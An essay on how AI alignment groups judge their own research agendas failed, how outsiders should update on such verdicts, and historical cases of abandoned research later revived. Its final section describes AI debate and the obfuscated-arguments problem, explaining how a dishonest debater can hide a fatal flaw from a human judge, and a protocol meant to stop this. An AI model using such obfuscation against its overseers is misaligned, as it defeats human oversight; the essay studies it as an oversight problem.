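Fear of damage to one's reputation may also be exaggerated. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding, which was their own for some and somebody else's for others. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst damage to reputation, scientists expected damage of 2.87 to themselves but rated the damage to others at 2.24. They also judged others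 less harshly for admitting a mistake (2.09) than for defending the finding (2.38).

These were imaginary cases, and *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites other research suggesting that scientists may be right to worry about failed replications. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied real scientists who had retracted a paper, comparing their earlier papers with others that had nearly identical citation histories. If someone else had reported the problem, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9%, and by 12.5% after five or more years. If the scientists had reported it themselves, citations did not fall significantly.

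This doesn't prove that reporting one's own mistakes protects a career. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, scientists may be more likely to report innocent mistakes, which readers would forgive anyway. Only about 22% of the retractions were self-reported, and the retracted papers themselves lost more than 80% of their citations whoever reported the problem. *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (Sharma and Mukherjee, 2023) covers 5,972 retracted papers and finds that their authors' collaboration networks changed little compared with those of co-authors who had never had a retraction. But it does not look separately at authors who had reported their own mistakes.

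A group that drops an agenda usually has less to fear than a scientist who retracts a paper, because its published results may still be correct. MIRI's theorem about logical induction is still true even though MIRI lost hope in agent foundations. Concern for reputation could still help explain why Redwood's first announcement of its classifier was too positive. Redwood admitted that the tone was misleading but did not say what caused it, and ordinary enthusiasm could also explain it.

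### Giving up too early

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes two opposite errors: abandoning a successful course of action too early and persisting with a futile one. Staw's experiment has no right answer, so it can't show how often people quit too early. Someone who moves money away from a division after five bad years may be prudent or hasty.

The case that alignment groups give up too early therefore depends more on reasoning than on experiments. The table lists five pressures that could make a group give up too early or overstate its failure.

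| Pressure | On record | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Short AGI forecasts make slow work look hopeless | Soares cited MIRI's sense of how far off AGI might be | MIRI's forecast was too short, and it dropped work that could have arrived in time |
| People in a pessimistic group expect failure and accept it readily | MIRI's leaders already doubted most alignment proposals they had seen | A more hopeful group would have continued after the same slow progress |
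| Tired researchers are relieved to stop | Redwood did not correct and repeat its classifier experiment, partly because this would have meant almost starting again | The team was tired, and a second attempt would have been worthwhile |
| Readers praise candour | One reader said Redwood's verdict displayed "important virtues" | Redwood expected such praise and made its verdict harsher to earn it |
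| A new plan looks better if the old one failed badly | DeepMind cited its slow progress with SAEs when explaining its new approach | The team exaggerated the failure to justify the change |

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon misleads a group only if it is wrong. If AGI is close, a group that expects it soon will judge slow projects more accurately than a group that doesn't. Pessimism can also be justified, and MIRI's leaders would say that theirs was.

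Some evidence suggests that people reward candour. For *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. They found that a scientist's reputation depended more on how the scientist pursued knowledge and responded to replications than on whether the original result was true. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that readers could treat a public admission of error as a sign that a researcher cares about accuracy. If they do, a group could improve its reputation by admitting to more error than it should.

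Redwood does not seem to have done so, since it didn't even claim a negative result, and its reader's praise came after the post.

By December 2025, DeepMind had more reason to emphasise its failure because it was using its experience with SAEs to argue for a different way of doing research. But it had also seen more evidence since its March post, so a stronger conclusion does not show that it exaggerated.

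### Blaming the wrong thing

A disappointing result can change what researchers look for. In a statement collected by Rohrer and colleagues, Richard Lucas describes excluding some people from a study of extraverts because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds this explanation convincing, but admits that he and his co-author would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted.

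Disappointed alignment researchers may also search their work for mistakes, and almost any ambitious experiment contains some. If Redwood's classifier had worked, the team might never have seen its contractors' incentives or the small number of retraining rounds as mistakes.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and blame the difficulty of the problem for a failure caused by their own poor work. This explanation may be more comfortable, since failing at something almost impossible need not be embarrassing. Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" comes close to this charge, but he did not claim that embarrassment played a part, so its role is conjecture. MIRI's leaders did not blame only the problem, since Soares allowed that poor implementation might be the cause.

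In 1992 Christopher Chabris reported evidence that the right side of the brain matters more than the left for skill at chess. He later told Rohrer and colleagues that he had analysed the data in many ways and published the most favourable result. He no longer trusts the experiment, but says its claims may still be true.

In the survey, another 14% of scientists weren't sure whether they had lost confidence in a finding. Some still believed the result but no longer believed their explanation of it, or the reverse. A research group may similarly have several different doubts about its agenda, and asking whether the agenda "failed" combines them into one answer.

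Outside critics also misjudge the causes of failure. Fetterman and Sassenberg mention an experiment from the 1970s in which people thought less of quiz contestants who gave wrong answers, even though the quizmasters could pick questions they knew the answers to. Critics of a research group may likewise see the staff's weaknesses more clearly than the difficulty of the task. Redwood's critics blamed its shortage of senior researchers, but more experienced teams had also struggled to make models robust.

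### Verdicts that nobody published

If a group quietly drops a line of work, researchers have no verdict from it to study. Rohrer and colleagues' project shows how few people come forward. About 12% of the scientists in their survey, roughly 38 people, had a case that would have met the project's strict conditions. The public call was open to psychologists everywhere, and its website had around 4,700 page views, but it produced only 13 statements.

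Nobody knows whether alignment groups disclose a loss of confidence as rarely as the scientists in that survey, but if they do, there are about five private losses of confidence for every public one. Alignment researchers often discuss failures on forums, which may make them more open, but some groups keep much of their work private.

Redwood's adversarial training work ended without a clear verdict. Redwood explained what went wrong with the injury classifier, but the best public account of how its later work on simpler tasks ended is a comment the team's adviser left on an outside critique. The critics also reported that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research. They had the impression that much of it went unpublished partly because it was relatively weak.

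ARC's attempt to create a formal language for heuristic arguments across mathematics is a less clear-cut case. Readers learned in 2025 from Matolcsi, who had left ARC, that it had deprioritized this project to concentrate on questions closer to neural networks. ARC may return to it, so the agenda is not necessarily abandoned.

The published verdicts are an unrepresentative sample of failures, because a group is more likely to explain a failure if it announced the project prominently, has readers who value candour, or has a new plan to present. All the groups behind the main verdicts had something else to work on, whereas an organisation that closes may have nobody left to write an account.

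The sample also omits groups that should have stopped but haven't, so even if every published verdict were correct, alignment researchers might still usually give up far too late.

### Which checks help

Redwood thanked four people for detailed feedback on its verdict: Holden Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka, Jacob Steinhardt and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Naming reviewers is useful because readers can ask them what they thought. But at least two had close ties to Redwood. Steinhardt was its adviser, and Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board and helped run its main funder, Open Philanthropy. They knew enough to notice a misleading account, but they also had an interest in how the project looked. Reviewers also don't necessarily agree with what they review.

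Published data lets people with no such ties find mistakes. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, who also contributed to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, had reported that women preferred more attractive make-up when their testosterone was high. A colleague who wanted to use their public data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the analysis. Jones and DeBruine checked it, found that the main effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Outsiders could not check MIRI's 2017 directions in this way. Data is less useful for deciding whether a group should have continued, because that depends on forecasts and on the alternatives.

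Recorded dissent helps readers assess whether a group has misjudged its own failure. In the notes to MIRI's January 2024 update, an employee argued for more technical research, which gave readers a reason to doubt the new priorities. Winer similarly reported that many of his colleagues at ARC were more hopeful about anomaly detection than he was. But readers can't tell how many other people disagreed and said nothing.

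People who have left can speak more freely. While he was at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write about the agenda, but kept putting it off because he couldn't describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He finished only after he quit. By then his memories were fading and the agenda was changing without him, so some of his criticisms may have been out of date. Former staff also have biases. Someone who resigns may want to believe that the work was hopeless, and someone looking for money to continue it, as Demski was, has reason to believe it was promising.

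A group could also let someone other than the agenda's creator decide whether to continue it. McNamara and colleagues found that changing the decision-maker reduced escalation in bank lending, as did closer monitoring, despite the side effect on risk ratings. Dunegan found conditional support for this in another working organisation. At MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had helped create the 2017 directions, which stopped being a priority because the two lost hope in them. A newcomer would have been less attached to the ideas but would also have understood them less well. Poor understanding could be a serious problem at ARC, given how hard Matolcsi found the plan to follow.

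## How much an outsider should change their mind

When a group declares its own agenda unsuccessful, outsiders should lower their estimate that the approach is workable. How much they should lower it depends mainly on how likely the group was to declare failure even if the approach would have worked.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an outsider gives an approach a 0.30 chance of being workable. The outsider thinks the group would declare failure with probability 0.6 if the approach is unworkable and 0.3 if it is workable, because groups sometimes give up on good ideas. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, which here is 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the group declares failure, the probability that the approach is workable falls to

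(0.30 × 0.3) / (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.6) ≈ 0.18

The outsider should become much more doubtful, but the approach still has better than a one in six chance. The result also depends on the starting figure, so someone who began at 0.60 would end at 0.43. The rate at which abandoned research later succeeds would be a better starting point than a guess.

Now suppose another group also declares that the approach has failed. If it reached its view independently, the ratio is again 2 and the probability falls to about 0.10. If there is instead a 55% chance that it would adopt the first group's opinion, it would declare failure with probability 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82 if the approach is unworkable, and about 0.69 if it is workable. The ratio is then only about 1.2, and the probability falls to about 0.15.

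The ratio also depends on the group's habits. A reviewer of AI charities gave little weight to MIRI's 2019 admission of slow progress, thinking that differences in groups' self-ratings mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" the groups are. The table shows how much this could matter, starting from 0.30 each time.

| Type of group | Chance of a verdict if unworkable | Chance of a verdict if workable | Probability of being workable after a verdict | Probability if no verdict comes |
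|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to give up | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| As in the example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Reluctant to admit failure | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Although MIRI's leaders doubted most alignment proposals, they had been hopeful about the 2017 directions for years, so their verdict on that project is more informative than their general pessimism would suggest. Redwood's first account of its classifier was too positive, so the group probably didn't tend to exaggerate its failures.

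### Is an admission of failure more believable?

People often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. American courts do something similar when they allow second-hand reports of what an absent person said, if the statement was so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Applied to a research group, the argument goes:

1. Admitting failure costs the group money, staff or reputation.
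2. The group knows this when it speaks.
3. People rarely make a costly statement unless they believe it.
4. The group is well placed to know whether its approach is workable.
5. So when a group says its approach has failed, it is probably right.

Announcing the failure in 2020 hurt MIRI, but not immediately. Some staff left, and the institute would need donations again one day, but it wasn't asking for money at the time. In the same update, MIRI announced a new $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a shorter notice, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), described its funding situation as "good".

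Readers responded well to Redwood's candour. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* scored 143 on the forum LessWrong, and the May announcement it corrected scored 142. Oliver Habryka, who had commented on a draft, later praised the team for not insisting on presenting its research in a positive light. Another reader thought the post was unfair to what Redwood had accomplished.

MIRI's change of priorities in January 2024 also won approval. One reader called it "humble" and another admired the institute's "epistemic humility", though a third feared it would discourage people from doing technical research.

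Redwood and MIRI gained some goodwill from their regular readers by admitting failure, but they also gave their critics something to use against them. Outside critics who reviewed Redwood in 2023 quoted its verdict on its own work while arguing that it lacked senior researchers. They also compared Redwood with MIRI, which people had once recommended largely on trust, before it announced that its research had failed.

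ARC's statements were hardly against its interest. Hilton mentioned the dropped approaches in passing, and Christiano presented giving up his earlier assumption as good news for the agenda.

The groups could probably foresee the criticism, and there is no sign that any of them was insincere. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that they were well placed to know whether their approaches were workable. A group knows better than anyone how slowly its work has gone and how much hope it has left, but it may not know whether the approach could ever work. Soares, for example, said he was uncertain why the 2017 directions had failed.

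This limits how much extra trust an admission deserves. If 0.05 of each chance of a verdict in the worked example came from groups that declared failure without believing it, and the downsides of admitting failure deterred those groups, the chances would become 0.55 and 0.25. The ratio would rise only from 2 to 2.2, and the probability that the agenda is workable would fall to 0.16 instead of 0.18. Most mistaken verdicts in this example come from groups that sincerely lost hope in a workable agenda, and the downsides of admitting failure don't prevent those mistakes.

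Any extra trust should also cover only the part of the statement that went against the group's own interest. MIRI's leaders also doubted other groups' proposals in the same update, and they may have been right, but criticising other people's ideas doesn't go against a group's interest.

### What silence means

If some groups admit failure, the silence of others may also be evidence about how their agendas are going. An audience that expects disclosure can infer bad news from silence, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (1981), respectively.

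Suppose four research groups know that their agendas have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of success. Each can prove its figure to donors at no cost, and none can fake it. If all four stay silent, donors will assume the average, 25%, so the groups at 40% and 30% gain by disclosing. Donors will then assume an average of 15% for the other two, so the group at 20% discloses as well. Only the group at 10% stays silent, and donors can work out its figure from its silence.

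Alignment research breaks almost every assumption in this example:

- **The group knows its own chances.** Soares didn't, and doubt was the commonest reason that the scientists surveyed by Rohrer and colleagues gave for keeping quiet.
- **It can prove them.** A researcher who feels less confused about optimization can't easily demonstrate this to a donor.
- **Disclosure costs nothing.** Redwood's critics estimated that writing up a project takes 10–20% of the time spent on it. MIRI also feared that publishing its results could help developers build dangerous systems.
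- **The audience expects disclosure.** Given MIRI's policy of secrecy, readers should have expected silence whether the work went well or badly. The institute reportedly took almost six months to decide whether to publish logical induction, one of its best results.
- **The group needs to persuade that audience.** According to the critics, Redwood's main funder already had access to its plans. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee explained that MIRI mainly seeks donors who will fund a range of unusual experiments without a detailed case for each.

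A group's silence is weak evidence either way. In the worked example, if a group always announces a loss of hope, its silence raises the probability that its approach is workable from 0.30 to 0.43. But the scientists in Rohrer and colleagues' survey had publicly disclosed only 17% of their losses of confidence. If alignment groups disclose at the same rate, silence raises the probability only to 0.31. Silence would be stronger evidence if a group had promised to report by a certain date whether its approach was working.

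### How closely the groups were connected

Several groups declared failure within a few years of each other. They shared people, funding and office space, so their declarations are not independent reasons to think alignment is hard.

Christiano, who proposed Redwood's injury experiment, also advised the group and sat on its board. He warned readers of a post recommending the experiment that he might be biased in its favour. Buck Shlegeris was a researcher at MIRI for two years before he went to Redwood. MIRI also helped set up Redwood's shared workspace and often encouraged researchers and engineers who didn't fit its own unusual research to apply for jobs at Redwood.

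MIRI's leaders also publicly endorsed Redwood's work. In a newsletter, MIRI (2021) advertised jobs at Redwood, including one that paid $30 an hour to try to trick its model, and quoted Yudkowsky saying he would like to see "more real alignment research of this type". Soares called Redwood one of the best places to do alignment research based on machine learning.

Open Philanthropy funded both MIRI and Redwood. MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from it by July 2022, according to the forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy lists a $9.42 million grant to Redwood for general support. It recommended another $3 million for Constellation, a Berkeley office that Redwood ran for people from roughly 20 organisations. Some of Open Philanthropy's own staff worked there. ARC's evaluations team used the office when the team was getting started, and hired several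 people who had come through Redwood's training programmes.

About ten people told Redwood's critics that they felt pressure at Constellation to conform or to defer to senior people and funders. A member of ARC's evaluations team replied that she had never felt the need to defer there, but said others might have a different experience. Both accounts are impressions, and the critics did not name the people who complained.

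Connections like these can lead groups to the same verdict even without pressure. People who eat lunch together may share a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and so lose hope in slow research at about the same time. Groups can also share a source of ideas. Christiano influenced both Redwood and ARC, so if he is a poor judge of which approaches are promising, both groups could get disappointing results for that reason, even if alignment is easier than it looks.

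The verdicts still have some value as separate evidence despite the ties. Christiano publicly disputed Yudkowsky's pessimism, and MIRI expected its next projects not to resemble the work popular elsewhere. Redwood's contractors found mistakes in the classifier regardless of what anyone at MIRI thought of the project. DeepMind's team had a different employer and tested SAEs on a public model, so its verdict is probably the most independent.

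The groups also judged different approaches. MIRI lost hope in its 2017 research directions, Redwood was disappointed by its classifier, and DeepMind was disappointed by SAEs. An outsider therefore shouldn't multiply these verdicts together to get something like the 0.10 in the worked example. The verdicts can be combined only as evidence about something the approaches share, such as the difficulty of alignment. Even then, each additional verdict should count for less than it would if the groups had no ties to each other.

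### The approach, the team and the time

Suppose an outsider estimates a 0.30 chance that an approach is workable, a 0.60 chance that the team can carry it out and a 0.50 chance that the project has enough time. If the three are independent and the project needs all of them, its chance of success is 0.09. The table shows how the outsider's estimates should change when the project fails.

| What the outsider knows | Approach workable | Team able | Enough time |
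|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The project failed | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| It failed, and the team was able | 0.18 | 1 | 0.41 |
| It failed, and the team was not able | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three estimates fall only slightly at first, because the project would probably have failed anyway. If the outsider then learns more about one of them, the other two change as well. For example, the failure counts more heavily against the approach if the team turns out to have been capable. If the team wasn't capable, the failure is no evidence against the approach, and the estimate for the approach returns to 0.30.

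Two well-informed readers can therefore draw different conclusions from Soares's statement. Someone who considers MIRI's researchers exceptionally able should lower their estimate of the theory behind the 2017 directions, while someone who thinks the researchers were bad at engineering should mostly lower their estimate of MIRI. Redwood's post listed many mistakes Redwood had made, so it should lower an outsider's estimate of adversarial training less than the same results would without those mistakes.

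A failed project can also answer a question that its verdict does not cover. In 2021, Yudkowsky wanted to know how many harmless sentences Redwood's classifier would have to exclude to exclude every violent one. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences and still missed some injuries. This result is useful for Yudkowsky's question, even though it disappointed Redwood.

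### A funder, a new researcher and a rival group

**A funder** is usually deciding whether to support the team's next project, so the approach that failed matters less than what the failure shows about the team's judgment. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked MIRI which of its failed projects had been reasonable bets when they began, and what its record showed about its ability to carry out new ones. The employee replied that a large research push in "2020/2021" had produced essentially nothing but was "absolutely the right bet", because the idea was speculative and might have been amazing. (The date leaves it unclear whether this was the 2017 directions.)

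That could well be true. If a group makes ten bets, each with a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. But a group with poor judgment could say the same about its failures. The best way to tell good judgment from poor is to compare the group's forecasts with its results. The employee thought MIRI's internal forecasts were "actually pretty calibrated" but gave no figures. A funder could ask to see those forecasts, and could ask for written ones before making the next grant.

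The funder should also consider how other groups will react. A team that admits failure after two years of a five-year project saves its funder three years of spending. If the funder then stops funding the team, other grantees will learn to hide their own failures.

**A new researcher** wouldn't have the old team's weaknesses or its strengths. Whether to take up an abandoned approach depends on whether it can work and whether there is still time, which depends partly on the researcher's own AGI forecast. A chance of 0.18 may be enough if the alternatives are crowded and almost nobody else will try this one. Before committing years to it, the researcher should ask people who worked on the project what went wrong, since their answers could move the estimate back towards 0.30 or close to zero. This is much easier with Redwood's classifier than with MIRI's 2017 directions, because former MIRI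 staff may not be free to explain.

**A rival group** should usually lower its estimate of its own approach's chance of success when another group declares failure, even though its approach may now look better by comparison. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that alignment is very hard. It gives its own approach a 0.1 chance of working if alignment is very hard and a 0.5 chance if it isn't, or 0.30 overall. If the other group's verdict was 1.5 times as likely if alignment is very hard as if it isn't, the probability that alignment is very hard rises to 0.6, and the rival's own chance of success falls to 0.26.

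An outsider should lose more confidence in a rival group that uses the same approach, unless that group can name a mistake it will avoid. For example, a group could repeat Redwood's experiment with better incentives for contractors and more frequent retraining. If the new classifier still missed obvious injuries, the group could no longer blame poor incentives or infrequent retraining.

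## Abandoned research programmes that were later revived

Some abandoned research has later been very successful. Today's AI models are neural networks, which most of their early researchers had given up on by 1970. An outsider judging an abandoned agenda would like to know how often this happens. Famous examples are a poor guide, because people remember the abandoned ideas that came back and forget the rest.

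This section counts a research programme as abandoned when most of the people working on it, or most of its funding, go elsewhere because of doubts about the work. It is revived when researchers again put serious effort into the same central idea after a gap of at least a few years. It is vindicated when it achieves what people had stopped hoping it would, and outsiders confirm or rely on the result. A revival requires only people and money, so it is weak evidence that the idea was good.

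These definitions leave some borderline cases. A programme still counts as abandoned if one or two people carry on alone. But MIRI's agent foundations researchers planned to continue as independents, so their programme may have lost only its sponsor. The count also depends on the date. In 1980, neural networks would have been classed as abandoned and never vindicated.

### How long to wait

Philosophers of science have argued about when it is reasonable to abandon a research programme. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories rather than one theory at a time. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims, which its supporters protect by adjusting less important assumptions. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they only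 explain away results that contradict the theory.

Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 claim that the atoms of all elements are made of hydrogen, so that every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but better purification didn't help. In the twentieth century, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one, which averages 35.5. Lakatos concluded that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record, and that journals and funders may reasonably refuse to publish or fund their work.

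Paul Feyerabend replied in "Consolations for the Specialist", in the same volume, that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit and are otherwise a "verbal ornament". If a programme may recover after ten bad years, it may also recover after eleven, so the standards never require anyone to stop. Feyerabend welcomed this conclusion because he didn't think science should have such rules.

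In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. People in this dispute tend to confuse the two. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue whichever approach is currently solving problems fastest. A chemist could therefore believe an established theory and still work on a promising rival.

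Laudan's rule is more useful to a funder than Lakatos's because it compares programmes by their current progress. But somebody still has to choose the period over which to measure that progress. A funder who follows the rule will also overlook any programme that is stalled for lack of a tool, and at best will return to it once progress picks up.

It also follows from Laudan's distinction that leaving a programme need not mean rejecting its central idea, as with Soares and the 2017 directions.

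### Neural networks

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the best-known revival in AI, the revival of neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The competing approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

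The simplest perceptron has a severe limitation. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

A threshold unit with two inputs outputs "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. Training can set the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold to any values, but no values make the unit output "yes" only when exactly one input is on. To output "yes" for each input alone, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. To output "no" when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it also outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

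Adding another layer of connections fixes it, but in the 1960s nobody knew a good way to train a network with several adjustable layers. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved several limits on single-layer machines. They were also pessimistic about machines with more layers, a view they described as an intuitive judgement.

Olazaran's dates suggest that neural network research was already declining before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), the book often said to have killed it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already turned to engineering applications outside the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966 and moved to robotics, using symbolic methods. Minsky and Papert's arguments were circulating by then and may have contributed, but both groups had also struggled with multilayer networks.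 Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had given him a part in a fairy tale.

Rosenblatt carried on. He was working on a perceptron called Tobermory that was supposed to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say aloud that it was a mouse. But he couldn't get the money for a large machine. The Office of Naval Research, probably his only backer, gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, a military agency that could give millions, preferred symbolic AI. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

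Marvin Denicoff, a Navy funding officer, told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers plead for "one more year, I would have done it, just one more million dollars". Rosenblatt was right about the potential of neural networks, but his plea would have sounded much like the others, which is Feyerabend's problem in practice. Another officer, Marshall Yovits, thought more money would have been pointless because the hardware of the time wasn't good enough.

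Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and others kept developing new kinds of neural network through the 1970s, away from the main centres of AI. In the mid-1980s, researchers popularised back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's mistake to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. This made it practical to train networks with several layers. By 1988 the field had revived enough that a study for ARPA's successor was suggesting it receive more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. The clearest vindication came only in the 2010s, when faster chips and much larger collections of data let neural networks overtake other methods at recognising images and speech.

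Olazaran, a sociologist, argues that the technical evidence didn't settle the dispute in 1969. Symbolic AI had more funding, more allies and better access to computers, so its supporters could get their interpretation of the book accepted. In a later article, he adds that the revival led people to rewrite the official history. His account explains why a narrow theorem about one kind of machine put people off a whole field. But his evidence also shows that the sceptics had a good technical point, since nobody at the time could train the networks that Rosenblatt needed. They were wrong to assume that nobody would ever find a way to do it.

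### Messenger RNA and gene therapy

Cells make proteins by following instructions carried by messenger RNA (mRNA). In principle, doctors could inject mRNA and have a patient's cells make a vaccine or a medicine. In 1990, researchers showed that mouse muscle produced a protein after being injected with mRNA. But mRNA broke down easily, was expensive to make and could cause severe inflammation. Most companies interested in genetic vaccines chose DNA instead.

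Katalin Karikó kept working on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania, although she failed to win grants and the university demoted her in 1995. Ordinary laboratory-made RNA causes inflammation because sensors in immune cells react to it as if it came from a virus. In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman published a way to reduce this inflammation by replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly different version found naturally in the body. The sensors reacted much less to the modified RNA.

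Other researchers solved the delivery problem by wrapping RNA in tiny droplets of fat, which protect it and carry it into cells. In late 2020, two mRNA vaccines that used both advances were about 95% effective against Covid-19. CureVac's vaccine used unmodified mRNA and was only about 48% effective. This suggests that the modification mattered, although CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants.

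Gene therapy, which gives patients a working copy of a faulty gene, had a more sudden setback. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the same university after his immune system reacted violently to an injected virus carrying the gene he lacked. US regulators stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and investors lost interest. Then, in trials in Paris and London that had successfully treated children born without a working immune system, five of 20 children developed leukaemia and one died. The virus used in these trials had inserted its gene where it could switch on genes that cause cancer.

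Gene therapy recovered mainly by changing the virus used to deliver genes. James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, agreed to restrictions that kept him from leading trials in people until 2010. Meanwhile, his laboratory discovered new members of a family of mostly harmless viruses. One of them carries the gene in a treatment that US regulators approved in 2019 for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In 2017 they had approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness.

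Gene therapy fits the definition of abandonment less well than the other cases, because many trials continued after 1999. It is also only partly vindicated, since it works for some diseases but patients have also died after high doses of the newer viruses. Still, in both medical programmes people could name the obstacle, which was inflammation in one case and a dangerous virus in the other, and each programme recovered after somebody removed it. There is more reason to hope for recovery when the obstacle is known than when nobody can explain the poor results.

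### Cold fusion

In March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using an electrode made of palladium, which absorbs hydrogen, and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and within months most scientists had dismissed it.

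A small group of believers kept working on cold fusion, and a much better-funded team later re-examined it. Google spent about $10 million on the work, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*, and recruited scientists from MIT, the University of British Columbia and other institutions. The team thought the original dismissal might have been premature, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). After several years, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect, though the work produced some useful results about materials.

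This didn't settle the matter completely, because earlier experimenters had reported excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain level. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the new team, explained in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion* that it is hard to keep the metal in that state long enough to measure it reliably. The team thought continued scepticism was justified but wanted more experiments under those conditions before anyone ruled cold fusion out.

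The team got a positive result in 2025. They fired a beam of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at palladium, which is an established way to cause a little fusion. Using electricity to load extra deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by about 15%. Ball wrote in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that this vindicated the team. The result supports their decision to study cold fusion again, but it doesn't vindicate cold fusion itself or Pons and Fleischmann, whose experiment had no beam. The new device also used far more energy than it released.

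### A case from alignment: AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person judges who won. Each debater can challenge a weak point in the other's argument, then a weak point in the defence of that point, until the dispute is about something small enough for the judge to check. They hoped the judge could trust a huge argument after seeing only one path through it.

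Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people playing the debaters had found a way to cheat. A dishonest debater could build an argument containing a fatal mistake that neither debater could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number nobody can factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. If the debate moves to one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each part. The judge almost always ends up looking at a small range that contains no factor.

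Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long. They were more worried by debates on physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. They had no fix, called the earlier hope "overly optimistic", and turned to other approaches, including imitative generalization, which preceded ELK. They had lost much of their confidence in debate, but other researchers kept testing it with language models, so the field never quite abandoned it.

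#### The new protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, Alice, is the prover. The other, Bob, only estimates probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
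3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates conflict with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. The points grow from round to round.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with that judgement.

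Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and one is false but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't point to one where he is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing, and Bob defeats her obfuscated argument by expressing the right amount of uncertainty.

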